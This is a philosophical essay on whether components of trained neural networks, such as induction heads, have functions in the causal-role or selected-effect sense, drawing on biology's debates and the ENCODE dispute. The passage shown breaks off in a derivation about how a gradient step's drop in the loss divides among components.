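# Causal-role and selected-effect functions in ablations of trained neural networks

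## What does it mean to say that part of a trained network is for something?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs, often say things like "this attention head is for copying repeated text". An attention head is a small part of a language model, and much of the field's work is finding what job each such part does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field "aims to describe the function of different network components".

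People use "for" and "function" in two senses, though, and the heart illustrates both. A heart makes a thumping sound as it pumps blood, but hardly anyone would say that it is for thumping. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, noted that "the heart functions as a pump" sounds right and "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong.

Someone could defend that preference by pointing to the body as it is today, where the heart's pumping helps to carry food, oxygen and wastes around and its sound adds nothing to that. Or they could point to ancestry. Animals with better pumps survived and left more descendants, so there are hearts today because hearts pumped. *We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'* quotes with approval a passage in which the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith uses "function" in this historical sense: "We mean that the heart evolved because it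 pumped blood". Both defences favour pumping, which makes the heart a good first example but a slightly misleading one, because a reader might conclude that the two senses always agree.

Confusing these two senses of "function" has already caused trouble in genome biology. Scientists in ENCODE, a large project that catalogued biochemical activity across human DNA, claimed that 80.4% of that DNA is functional. They had counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it showed the kinds of activity that known genes show. *On causal roles and selected effects* objects that cells are noisy, so DNA can be active by accident. The deeper problem it raises is that an effect need not be a function. Certain repeated DNA sequences cause Huntington's disease, but that does not make causing the disease their function. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect”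 in Genome Biology*, traced much of the confusion in their field to this double meaning. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they switch off part of a network, see a behaviour fail, and conclude that training put the part there to produce the behaviour.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. A language model is a network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words known as tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights so that these predictions improve. The measure of how bad they are is the loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. It is close to zero when the network was nearly certain of the right token, and it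 grows as that probability shrinks. The loss over a body of text is the average:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $N$ for the number of tokens. Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, a network can become much better at something rare, such as arithmetic, while its loss barely changes.

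The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeats one small step a great many times:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient descent step moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the loss on the current batch of text, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The formula has no term for attention heads or for copying. Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers design the training process, and the network learns its capabilities during training. So there is usually no engineer who put a given head in place to copy text and could say what it is for.

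Developers normally train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses a very large and general collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on narrower material, such as examples of helpful answers. At any point during training, a developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The finished network is the network with the weights it has when training ends.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token position and update these lists in a series of layers. Attention heads within the layers carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then brings in information from the positions with high weights. A component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out and alter, such as an attention head, a neuron or a group of weights.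 A circuit, or mechanism, is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Researchers ablate a component by disabling it, replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and then measure what changes. If the network copies text less well with an attention head disabled, that is evidence that the head contributed to the copying.

### The induction head

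The best-known mechanism of this kind completes repeated sequences. Suppose that token A appears in a text with token B right after it, and that A turns up again later on:

A B … A

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of the continuation "sat on the mat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as "a circuit whose function is to look back over the sequence", find what followed the current token last time, and predict the same again.

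Completing a repeated sequence such as "cat sat" takes two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds to every position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "sat" records "cat". When "cat" appears a second time, a head in a later layer, the induction head proper, attends mostly to the position whose record matches "cat". It copies forward the "sat" it finds there, which makes "sat" a more probable next token. One head could not do this alone in a standard transformer, because an attention score depends only on what the two positions contain, and the position of "sat" contains nothing about the token before it until an earlier head adds that information. Accordingly, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models.

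The rule works for any A and B, so it is more than a memorised table of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head requires this generality. They show a model a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes that token more likely as the next output. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of English cannot help a head pass the test. Heads meet the two conditions to varying degrees, though some score far above chance.

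This defines an induction head by its present behaviour. A head that passes the test is an induction head however it came about, and researchers can run the test without knowing anything about the training.

Olsson and colleagues also followed 34 transformers through training and performed more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in the smaller ones. They measured in-context learning, the extent to which a model predicts better when it has more preceding text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They did not run these ablations on their full-scale models, and their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there is correlational.

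### Two readings of one sentence

The claim that a head is "for" copying repeated text can mean that the head now contributes to the network's capacity to copy such text, which is its causal-role function. It can also mean that training built or kept the head because it contributed to that copying, which is its selected-effect function.

Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, call the first kind of function causal-role function and the second selected-effect function, and both terms are still in use. Natural selection works on populations of organisms that reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, so it is an open question whether training selects anything in the biologist's sense. Until that is answered, "selected for copying" can serve only as shorthand for the second reading.

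The readings are independent. Cummins imagines a visitor to a ruin who takes an upright stone for the pointer of a sundial. The stone is a fragment that fell when the building collapsed and stuck in a mosaic of the zodiac. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so telling the time is what it does for them. But nobody put it there to cast a shadow, and its usefulness doesn't explain why it is there.

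A trait can also have a function that it doesn't currently perform. According to the philosopher Garson, whether a trait has a function depends entirely on its history, while whether it can perform that function depends on its present condition. One of his examples is the zebra, whose stripes deter biting flies, according to the leading theory. A zebra born in a northern zoo without these flies still has stripes because they deterred flies from its ancestors, even though its own stripes deter none.

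With the heart's two effects added, that makes all four combinations of present contribution and past selection:

| | Training built or kept the head because it helped with copying | Training built or kept the head for another reason, or for none |
|---|---|---|
| **The head helps with copying now** | The ordinary case (compare the heart's pumping) | A co-opted part (compare the fallen stone) |
| **The head does not help with copying now** | A vestige (compare the zoo zebra's stripes) | No function in copying on either reading (compare the heart's sound) |

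We can imagine an attention head for each cell. In the ordinary case, names and phrases recur often in the training text, so a head that copies them lowers the loss. Gradient descent strengthens the head over many steps because it lowers the loss, and the finished network still relies on it.

For the co-opted part, suppose that the training text never repeats itself word for word, and that training builds the head because it links pronouns to the names they stand for, which helps with prediction. When a user later pastes in a contract with the same clause on every page, the head also contributes to copying the clause, although copying had nothing to do with its origin.

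A vestige could arise if pretraining produces a copying head and later training produces other heads that copy better, so that the outputs stop depending on the old head. Its weights may well survive, since erasing them would lower the loss little, if at all.

Most heads in a large network would fall in the last cell because they have nothing to do with copying. Others would fall there even though they appear to copy. For example, a head's output might grow whenever text repeats, as a side effect of some other computation, while no later part of the network uses the signal. This growth is a by-product, like the sound of the heart, and a researcher who only recorded the head's activity could easily mistake it for a copying head.

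These heads are hypothetical, and experiments would have to show whether real networks contain all four kinds. Disabling the head would damage copying in both cells of the top row but in neither cell of the bottom row. Ablation therefore at first seems to distinguish the rows but not the columns.

### What a finished network leaves open

Biologists who study anatomy also face this difficulty. According to Amundson and Lauder, they consider it virtually impossible to establish from a particular structure how selection acted on it in the past. They can measure what a jaw does, but they can't study the ancestral populations in which it evolved, because those populations no longer exist.

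A network's history need not be lost in this way, because developers can save checkpoints and rerun the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points to public model families such as Pythia, which come with intermediate checkpoints and published training text, so anyone can follow a mechanism as it forms. It also observes that most work in the field nevertheless treats the trained model as static. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) agrees that interpretability has mostly described what mechanisms networks have learned, and says there is ample room for work on how and why they form. Researchers often have to treat a model as static, because many developers publish a model's weights without its checkpoints or training text.

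That leaves many claims of the form "this component is for that behaviour" resting on the finished network alone. Suppose a researcher has the final weights and can run any ablation, on any component and with any input, but has no checkpoints, no record of the training data and no way to retrain the network. What can that researcher learn about why training produced the mechanism?

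## What are the two accounts of function?

In the 1960s most philosophers of science assumed that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. On this view, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. Cummins thought this assumption had spoiled nearly everything written on the subject. Many things can circulate blood, including artificial pumps, so the need for circulation can't explain why vertebrates have hearts rather than some other pump. He argued that the heart's pumping explains how blood circulates, not why the heart is there.

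### A part's role in a capacity

Cummins starts from a familiar way of explaining a complicated thing's capacity to do something. We break the capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts, then show how the parts work together. An assembly line can make its product because each worker does one task and the line puts the tasks in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but the worker's function on the line is the task we cite to explain how the line makes the product.

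More exactly, a part $x$ of a system $s$ has the function of doing $\varphi$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the system's capacity to do $\psi$, if and only if

- $x$ can do $\varphi$ in $s$, and
- $A$ appropriately and adequately explains how $s$ can do $\psi$, and does so partly by appeal to $x$'s capacity to do $\varphi$.

Cummins wrote long before anyone had trained a transformer, but his definition fits the induction head as easily as it fits the heart:

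| | Heart | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Part ($x$) | The heart | The later of the two attention heads |
| Its capacity ($\varphi$) | Pumping | Finding what followed the current token last time and copying it forward |
| Containing system ($s$) | The circulatory system | The transformer |
| Capacity to explain ($\psi$) | Carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body | Completing repeated sequences |
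| Analysis ($A$) | The heart drives blood through vessels that reach every organ | An earlier head records which token came before each position, and the induction head matches the current token against these records |

The first condition concerns what the part can do now, and neither condition depends on where the part came from, so the fallen stone could function as a sundial's pointer.

Because a function is relative to an analysis, one part can have several functions. If an assembly line makes two products, the same worker may have a different function in making each. Even making a thumping sound can be a function of the heart. Cummins says that if we were explaining some psychological disposition by appeal to the sound, "the heart functions as a noise-maker" would not seem odd at all. The statement sounds wrong out of context because people normally have circulation in mind.

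The definition doesn't require the part to be necessary either. The function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, even though a healthy right kidney would remove the waste without it. Similarly, if a network copies text just as well after a researcher disables a head, the head may still have been doing some of the copying before.

On Cummins's account, a part can also have a function without benefiting its owner. He imagines that flying stops helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because they have plenty of food and no serious predators. Biologists would still want to explain how pigeons fly, and the wings would still have a function in that explanation.

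### Why the part is there

Two years before Cummins's article, in 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright had put the reason for a part's presence at the centre of its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his formula as it stood in 1976. The function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

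The heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its thumping meets only the first. Hearts produce the thumping, but it doesn't explain why hearts exist.

Wright kept "because" broad so that a single formula would cover both tools and organs, and so that a creationist could use it as well as a Darwinian. Cummins objected that if hearts are in some sense there "because" they pump, then that sense of the word needs explaining as much as "function" does. The broad wording also admits unwanted cases. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, the current flows through him because he is holding the pole, and he is still holding it because the current flows through him. The formula implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity through his body. Wright later conceded this and required the effect to be a "virtue", which for a product of natural selection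 means an adaptive effect.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead tied the "because" to a particular kind of history. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough definition. An item has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of the copied features, and if it exists because they did F. An item also has F as a proper function if it was made by a device that has the function of getting F done and normally does so by making items of that kind. This holds even if the item is misshapen and can't do F.

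In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) defends a definition of function specifically for biology. On this definition, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness is roughly an organism's success in passing on genes, through its own offspring or through relatives. Your heart's function therefore depends on what your ancestors' hearts did, not on how well your own heart pumps.

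A common objection to the selected-effect account is that William Harvey, who discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, knew nothing of natural selection and so can't have meant a selected effect by "function". Millikan replies that she isn't describing what people have in mind when they use the word. She means her definition to be like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, which is true of what people called water before chemistry existed. Neander thinks it is a mistake to give up analysing concepts, and she analyses the concept that biologists use.

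Philosophers also dispute whether all this belongs to one tradition. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) describes much of the work since 1973 as refinement of Wright's original idea. Millikan denies that her analysis overlaps with Wright's at all, since his "because" does not refer to past causes. The difference matters for anyone with only a finished network to study, because on Millikan's and Neander's definitions, a claim about selected-effect function is a claim about past events.

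Cummins objected in advance to any theory of this kind. His example is the contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water from single-celled organisms called protozoans. Each protozoan has a vacuole because the genetic plan it inherited specifies one, and mutation produces such plans regardless of what the vacuole does. Selection can eliminate bad plans but can't alter them, so in Cummins's view the vacuole's usefulness does not explain why a protozoan has it. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, McClamrock (1993) replies that Cummins misrepresents how functions figure in evolutionary explanations. A defender of selected effects can also accept Cummins's description of selection and reply that the vacuole's usefulness helps explain why the plan has survived for today's protozoans to inherit, even if it doesn't explain how the plan arose.

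### Origin and recent maintenance

Natural selection favored the forelimbs of penguins' distant ancestors because they were good for flying. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, flying would still be a function of penguin flippers, which few biologists would accept. Godfrey-Smith proposed a "modern history" theory in 1994 to deal with such cases. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) quotes him as saying that functions are the dispositions or effects that explain "the recent maintenance of the trait under natural selection".

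Selection can maintain a trait long after every member of the species has it, because new mutations that damage the trait keep arising and the animals that carry them leave fewer offspring. How far back "recent" selection goes depends on the trait. The philosopher Paul Griffiths suggested a period long enough for the trait to have started to degenerate if it had contributed nothing to fitness. Penguins have been flightless for longer than that, so their flippers have no function in flying. Selection has maintained the flippers because penguins use them to swim.

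Selection needs variation, so if no harmful mutations of a trait arose for a while, there would be no recent selection for it. Under the theory, even a vital trait would then lose its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Schwartz suggested adding that a trait keeps its function through such a gap as long as it remains useful.

Applied to networks, the modern-history version would base an attention head's function on the effect that led training to keep it, even if training had first built the head for something else. It also gives a clear way to classify parts whose past and present roles differ.

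A vestige is a part that persists although the effect it was selected for no longer matters. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the human appendix as an example. It evolved because it housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls, but people no longer need to digest cellulose. Digesting cellulose is still a function of the appendix if any past selection counts, but only a former function on the modern-history theory. Some biologists think the appendix still helps in other ways, for instance by sheltering useful gut bacteria. If so, it is a vestige only with respect to digesting cellulose.

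An exaptation is a part that arose for one reason, or for none, and has been co-opted for another use. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word in 1982. One of their examples is the feather, which may have spread because it kept animals warm and helped them fly only later. Once birds depended on flight, selection would have removed feathers that were bad for flying. Flight is therefore a function of feathers on the modern-history theory, even though it played no part in their origin.

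A by-product is a part or effect that arose as a side effect of something that was selected. Blood is red because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in it, is red, but selection favoured haemoglobin for carrying oxygen. Philosophers would say that there was selection *of* a red protein but not selection *for* redness. A by-product can later become useful without having been selected for that use. For example, doctors listen to the heart's sound to diagnose disease, which may well keep some patients alive.

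### Too many functions, and no broken parts

Critics of Cummins say his account assigns functions too freely. He raises the worry himself with a deliberately silly analysis. Every part of a mammal's circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds make up a "circulatory noise". The heart can beat at different rates, which explains how the noise can have different tempos. All of this is true, so the worry is that his account would make producing a throbbing noise a function of the heart.

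Cummins answers that some analyses are hardly worth giving. An analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity of the whole, when they are different in kind from it, and when the parts need a complicated organisation to produce it. By all three criteria, explaining how a machine solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros is a good analysis. Explaining the circulatory noise is a poor one, because the parts' sounds simply add up to the overall sound. Cummins admits that the criteria set no sharp boundary, and that talk of functions only makes more sense in some cases than in others.

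His answer deals with the noise but not with harder examples. Millikan points out that in the water cycle, which keeps soil moist enough for plants to grow, clouds arguably have the function of making rain. The water cycle has a real organisation, yet clouds have no purpose. A tumour is a harder case still, because an account of how it gets its blood supply might be as intricate as any in physiology and would assign functions to the tumour's parts. Someone who wants "function" to imply purpose or benefit will find this unacceptable. It matters little to a researcher who wants to know how a system works, since the mechanism behind a network's false answers deserves analysis as much as the mechanism behind its true ones. It becomes a problem if the researcher then treats the word "function" as evidence that training favoured the result.

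Malfunction is a more serious problem for Cummins. His definition requires a part to be able to perform its function. A diseased heart that can't pump therefore doesn't have the function of pumping, although we call it diseased because it should be pumping. Millikan's examples include a can opener that won't open a can however hard you force it, and a train brake made with string, which Christopher Robin in the Winnie-the-Pooh stories calls a very good brake that hasn't worked yet.

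Millikan rejects the natural reply that we call a diseased heart defective by comparison with most hearts, which do pump. She doesn't think typical performance can be what matters, because mating displays are for attracting a mate even if most displays fail. Nor is similarity enough to group the broken item with the working ones, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar. On her account, the diseased heart belongs with the others because of its ancestry. It is a copy, by way of the genes, of hearts that pumped, so it is a heart and ought to pump.

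Someone who prefers Cummins's account can still choose a standard, such as the circulation of a healthy person, and describe how the diseased heart departs from it. But the standard then comes from the person doing the analysis. Likewise, a researcher who calls an attention head "broken" on causal-role grounds alone has to choose a standard and state it, such as the head at an earlier checkpoint or what the developers wanted.

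### The accidental double

The best-known objection to the selected-effect account is a thought experiment, which Millikan herself describes, about a being with no past. Randomly drifting molecules come together by accident to form an exact double of your body, with something in its chest that pumps blood just as your heart does. On Millikan's account, this object does not have the function of pumping, because it was not copied from your heart or from anything else. On Cummins's account, it has every function that your heart has.

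Many people find it obvious that the double's heart is for pumping. Millikan compares them to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. They know the language, but the sample has enough of the usual marks to mislead them. She says that in the real world, nothing remotely as complex as a human body has ever appeared without the right sort of history, so present structure is a reliable sign of proper function. But structure is only evidence of that function, just as litmus paper turning red is only evidence of acidity.

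This is a reasonable defence of a definition that Millikan offers for explaining the actual world, although it won't satisfy anyone who wants a definition to fit every imaginable case. It also shows what kind of evidence the two accounts need. Any test of how an organ performs today, including removing it to see what fails, would come out the same for you and for your double. To infer past selection from present structure, we also need to know that complex organs don't appear by accident. Even then, we can infer only that the organ had some suitable history, not which of its ancestral effects mattered in that history.

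A mutation that gives an animal a useful new trait raises a similar problem to the double, but is less fanciful. García-Valdecasas and Deacon repeat the standard complaint that, under selected-effect theory, the trait has no function, however much it helps the animal, because it hasn't yet been selected for. A defender has to accept this and say that the trait is useful from the start but acquires a selected-effect function only in later generations. That seems less strange given that the trait can have a causal-role function immediately.

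### Other accounts, and pluralism

Some philosophers reject both accounts. Christopher Boorse's goal-contribution account says that a part's function is its typical contribution to the organism's survival and reproduction. Organisational accounts say that a part has a function if it helps maintain a living body's organisation, which in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, keeps the body's cells alive, including its own. On this view the double's heart would soon have a function without ancestors. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call selection a passive filter, which can only pass or block organisms that have already done the physical work of surviving and reproducing. They argue that a theory based on selection can't explain that work or separate proper functions from incidental ones. They would define function by the work an organism does to counter its own tendency towards disorder.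 This seriously challenges selected effects as a complete theory of biological function, though they grant that the theory explains a trait's presence without making later events cause earlier ones. Their alternative and the organisational accounts are hard to apply to a finished network, because its weights do not rebuild or maintain themselves.

Many philosophers are pluralists, who accept that biologists use "function" in more than one legitimate sense. The heart's causal-role function helps explain how the body moves its blood around, while the effect that selection favoured helps explain why people have hearts. These explanations answer different questions, so a person can accept both without contradiction.

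The two kinds of function are connected, since a trait with a selected-effect function must have had a causal role in the past, though it may no longer have it. For example, hearts could be selected for pumping only if pumping contributed to some capacity of the animals that had them. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, treats a trait's proper functions as the functions it has in a Cummins-style explanation of its ancestors' fitness.

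Pluralists disagree about which fields need which account of function. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists, who study how bodies work, can't rely on causal roles alone and leave selected effects to evolutionary biologists. She argues that physiologists also need a notion of normal, proper function, even if such functions are selected effects and do no causal work of their own. Philosophers also disagree about how much counts as selection. Garson, among others, extends it to processes without reproduction, such as the competition between connections in a developing brain.

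### The ENCODE dispute

In 2012, the ENCODE project reported that 80.4% of the human genome showed some activity, such as being copied into RNA, in at least one type of cell. Many readers took this as the end of "junk DNA", the idea that most of the genome does nothing that selection would preserve. But ENCODE did not measure whether selection would preserve the activity it detected.

Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 that selection was estimated to protect less than 10% of the genome against harmful mutations. If 80% was functional, then at least 70% of the genome had functions that selection did not protect. That could be true only if mutations in that DNA never occurred or were never harmful, and they thought both absurd. They also accused ENCODE of a logical error in inferring function from activity.

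In the same year W. Ford Doolittle made an argument based on genome size. Some organisms, such as lungfish, have far more DNA than humans. Suppose someone ran the ENCODE project on them and found that the number of "functional" elements rose with the amount of DNA. Doolittle offered two explanations that he found more plausible than lungfish being much more complex than humans. ENCODE's definition might include many sites that biologists would not ordinarily call functional, or larger genomes might spread the same functions over more DNA.

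The evidence behind ENCODE's 80% figure does not establish causal-role functions, though people sometimes describe the dispute as a clash between causal-role and selected-effect functions, with ENCODE on the causal-role side. Cummins asks for a capacity of the containing system and an analysis that explains that capacity by what the part can do. When a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, the copying is an effect, but nobody has yet shown that it helps the cell do anything. Deleting the DNA and finding that the cell can no longer do something would be much better evidence of a causal role. Ablating an attention head is an experiment of this stronger kind, whereas recording that the head becomes active when text repeats is closer to what ENCODE did.

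Even deleting the DNA would not show whether selection had preserved it for that effect. The estimates that Graur and colleagues relied on came from comparing genomes across species. Selection removes harmful mutations, so DNA in which mutations do harm changes more slowly over millions of years than DNA in which they make no difference. Recording more activity in one person's cells would not have revealed this difference in rate.

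## Does gradient descent select mechanisms?

Biologists who compare genomes can assume that natural selection was at work, but nobody can yet assume that gradient descent, which works on only one set of weights, selects anything. If it doesn't select in any useful sense, no attention head has a selected-effect function, and it is always false to say that training selected a head for copying.

Accounts of selection usually require that items vary, that some variants do better than others because of an effect they have, and that these variants last or leave copies, so that the difference adds up over time.

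Gradient descent clearly meets the requirement about effects. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every calculation the network made, so the update to a head's weights depends on how the head's output affected the predictions. If the head made the right tokens more probable by copying them, and stronger copying would have made them even more probable, the update strengthens the copying.

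Gradient descent avoids a difficulty that natural selection faces. Cummins objected that selection can eliminate genetic plans but can't alter them. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) similarly suspects that selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but not why any particular zebra has them. Gradient descent calculates how a network's weights affect the loss and then alters those same weights, so it can help explain why one particular network has a copying head.

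Gradient descent also meets the requirement that successful variants last. Each step makes a small change to the existing weights, so whatever earlier steps built carries over, but so do useless weights. Under plain gradient descent, a weight with a zero gradient stays the same, whereas weight decay, a common addition, steadily shrinks it.

Variation is the hardest requirement for gradient descent to meet. The gradient describes the effect of slightly different weights, but no network with those weights ever exists to compete with the actual one. The changes are also directed, since each gradient step goes in the direction predicted to reduce the loss, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would help.

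### Does it matter that the variants are hypothetical?

Neuroevolution, a less common way of training networks, does use real variants. It makes small random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them according to the loss. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that when the mutations are very small, neuroevolution is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise and leaves the path of gradient descent. In their simulations, the correspondence also held for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

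A process that tries out real variants can follow the same average path as one that doesn't. It is therefore hard to believe that whether a mechanism has a selected-effect function depends entirely on this difference. It may also be impossible to tell from the finished weights which process produced them.

A shared formula is weaker evidence of kinship than it looks, however. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) brings natural selection and gradient descent under one law:

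$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in whatever is adapting, $f$ is the force towards better performance, $M$ rescales that force, $b$ is a bias such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise. For plain gradient descent, $f$ is the downhill slope of the loss, $M$ is the step size $\eta$, and the other terms are zero. But the law also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, a technique for solving equations. Few people would say that Newton's method selects anything, so fitting the law can't be enough for a process to count as selection.

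Some writers count gradient descent as selection anyway. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) require only that a process generate possible solutions, by any means, and keep the better ones over time. They borrow Donald Campbell's example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that, when blocked, tries one direction after another until it finds a clear one. They see two such processes in deep learning, one inside the other. The inner loop follows the slope of the loss to better weights, and the outer loop tries different hyperparameters (settings such as the step size).

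Nielson and Elton's definition is too broad to settle whether gradient descent selects mechanisms. It includes every search algorithm, even one that finds the shortest route across a map, and nobody thinks that each stretch of the route acquires a proper function that way. The inner loop also doesn't really compare candidates, since ordinary gradient descent moves to the new weights without checking that they are better than the old ones and doesn't go back if they are worse.

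Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, draw a different comparison with biology. They compare training a network to development, with the weights as the growing body. Backpropagation adapts the weights to their surroundings, much as blood vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen. Evolution, in their account, happens among the algorithms that researchers publish. Each year's conference papers vary, inherit features from earlier papers, and succeed or fail. One formula for a neuron's output, ReLU, has spread in this way, while an older one, tanh, has declined. On this view, selection has shaped the learning procedure, and a copying head is a product of development.

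### Retention without copying

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2017) offers the most direct way to extend selected-effect functions to things that don't reproduce. It holds that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction, or differential retention, within a population. Synapses, the connections between neurons, don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. On this theory, that is enough to give them new functions during an animal's life. Trial-and-error learning can also create new functions. If an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and so keeps crying that way, attracting the father becomes a function of the piercing cry.

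He argues that the older theory is valuable because it explains why traits exist and allows for malfunction. Differential retention also does both, so he considers it arbitrary to require copying.

The standard objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet no biologist would say that their hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson replied that selection needs a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson answered that members of a population interact with many others, while a rock in a pile touches only its neighbours. His critics then proposed a rockfall and a rock tumbler, where every rock may hit many others. Garson accepts that his reply doesn't exclude these cases, and he has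 revised the theory in response.

Could a network's components form a population of the kind he wants? A toy network shows that they can at least compete. Let its output be the sum of two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which stand for the contributions of two components, and let the correct output be 10. With the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - w_1 - w_2)^2$$

gradient descent raises each number in proportion to the remaining error, $10 - w_1 - w_2$. As $w_1$ grows, the error shrinks, and so does the pressure on $w_2$ to grow. In a language model, a head that already copies well may likewise leave a second head with little to gain from copying.

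The losers in this competition stay in the network, though. A transformer ends training with as many heads as it had at the start, and training strengthens or weakens particular settings of their weights. Garson also wants functions to be facts independent of anyone's interests. He therefore prefers populations defined by causal interaction to ones like "the wolf population of Idaho", whose boundaries someone has to decide. Heads are at least part of the network's design, but researchers also study directions in activation space and groups of weights that they have marked out themselves. It is doubtful that these are members of a population in his sense.

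Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, thinks the generalised theory is unnecessary because Millikan's account already covers synapses. A synapse doesn't descend from other synapses, but the brain has an evolved mechanism for producing and pruning connections, and the synapse can derive its function from that mechanism's function. The same argument applies to neural networks and fits the comparison with development. Researchers keep using gradient descent because it produces networks that predict well, so a head could derive a function from the training procedure that made it. But this gives every useful head the same very general function of helping to lower the loss. To show that a particular head is for copying, a researcher would still have to find out how it came to lower the loss in that run.

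### Functions that come from learning

Teleosemantics has given philosophers another reason to ask whether training confers functions. According to this theory, what an internal state represents depends on its function, which explains misrepresentation as a state's failure to do what it is supposed to do. If training can't confer functions, the theory implies that a network's internal states represent nothing, except perhaps through the intentions of the network's designers.

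In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) argues that learning can give a system functions directly. On his account, a system has a task function when it reliably produces an outcome across different conditions and some process has stabilised that behaviour because of its results. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to the system's own survival. He accepts, as Millikan does, that an accidental duplicate of such a system would initially have no task functions.

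In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this line of thought to language models. They think it is widely accepted that training resembles learning, but less clear that it involves the relevant kind of selection. They say one could argue that networks undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because developers make so many choices in building them. In any case, they follow Shea in thinking that learning alone may be enough.

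Coelho Mollo and Millière then distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which may concern the world. A likely source of ultimate functions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model gives several answers to the same prompt and people rank them by criteria such as truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. They argue that this process gives the first model the function of making true statements, so that a false statement is a failure by the model's own standard. A sceptic could reply that the process rewarded a slightly different effect, that of producing answers people *judged* true.

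Their claim is about whole models and doesn't imply that each head has its own function. A talk announced by Umeå University concerns a lower level, the lists of numbers that represent words in Word2Vec, an early and much simpler language model. The talk also addresses how far designers' intentions determine an artefact's functions.

Some people would leave history out of the account. The philosopher Rosa Cao observes that historical theories of representation fit poorly with many people's intuitions about accidental doubles, and with the practice of neuroscientists and psychologists, who attribute representations freely. This is a good reason to doubt that history determines what a network represents, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it determines why the network contains a given head, which is a historical question on any view.

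### Dividing up a fall in the loss

Garson and Shea both make functions depend on what helped in the past, so it would be useful to measure how much each component helped. For a single small step of plain gradient descent, the calculation is short. The change in the loss is roughly the slope for each weight times the distance that the weight moves, added up over all the weights. Gradient descent moves each weight by $-\eta$ times its slope, so each weight contributes $-\eta$ times its slope squared. If we divide the weights into components $c$ that don't overlap, then

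$$L(w - \eta\nabla L) - L(w) \approx -\eta \sum_c \lVert \nabla_c L \rVert^2$$

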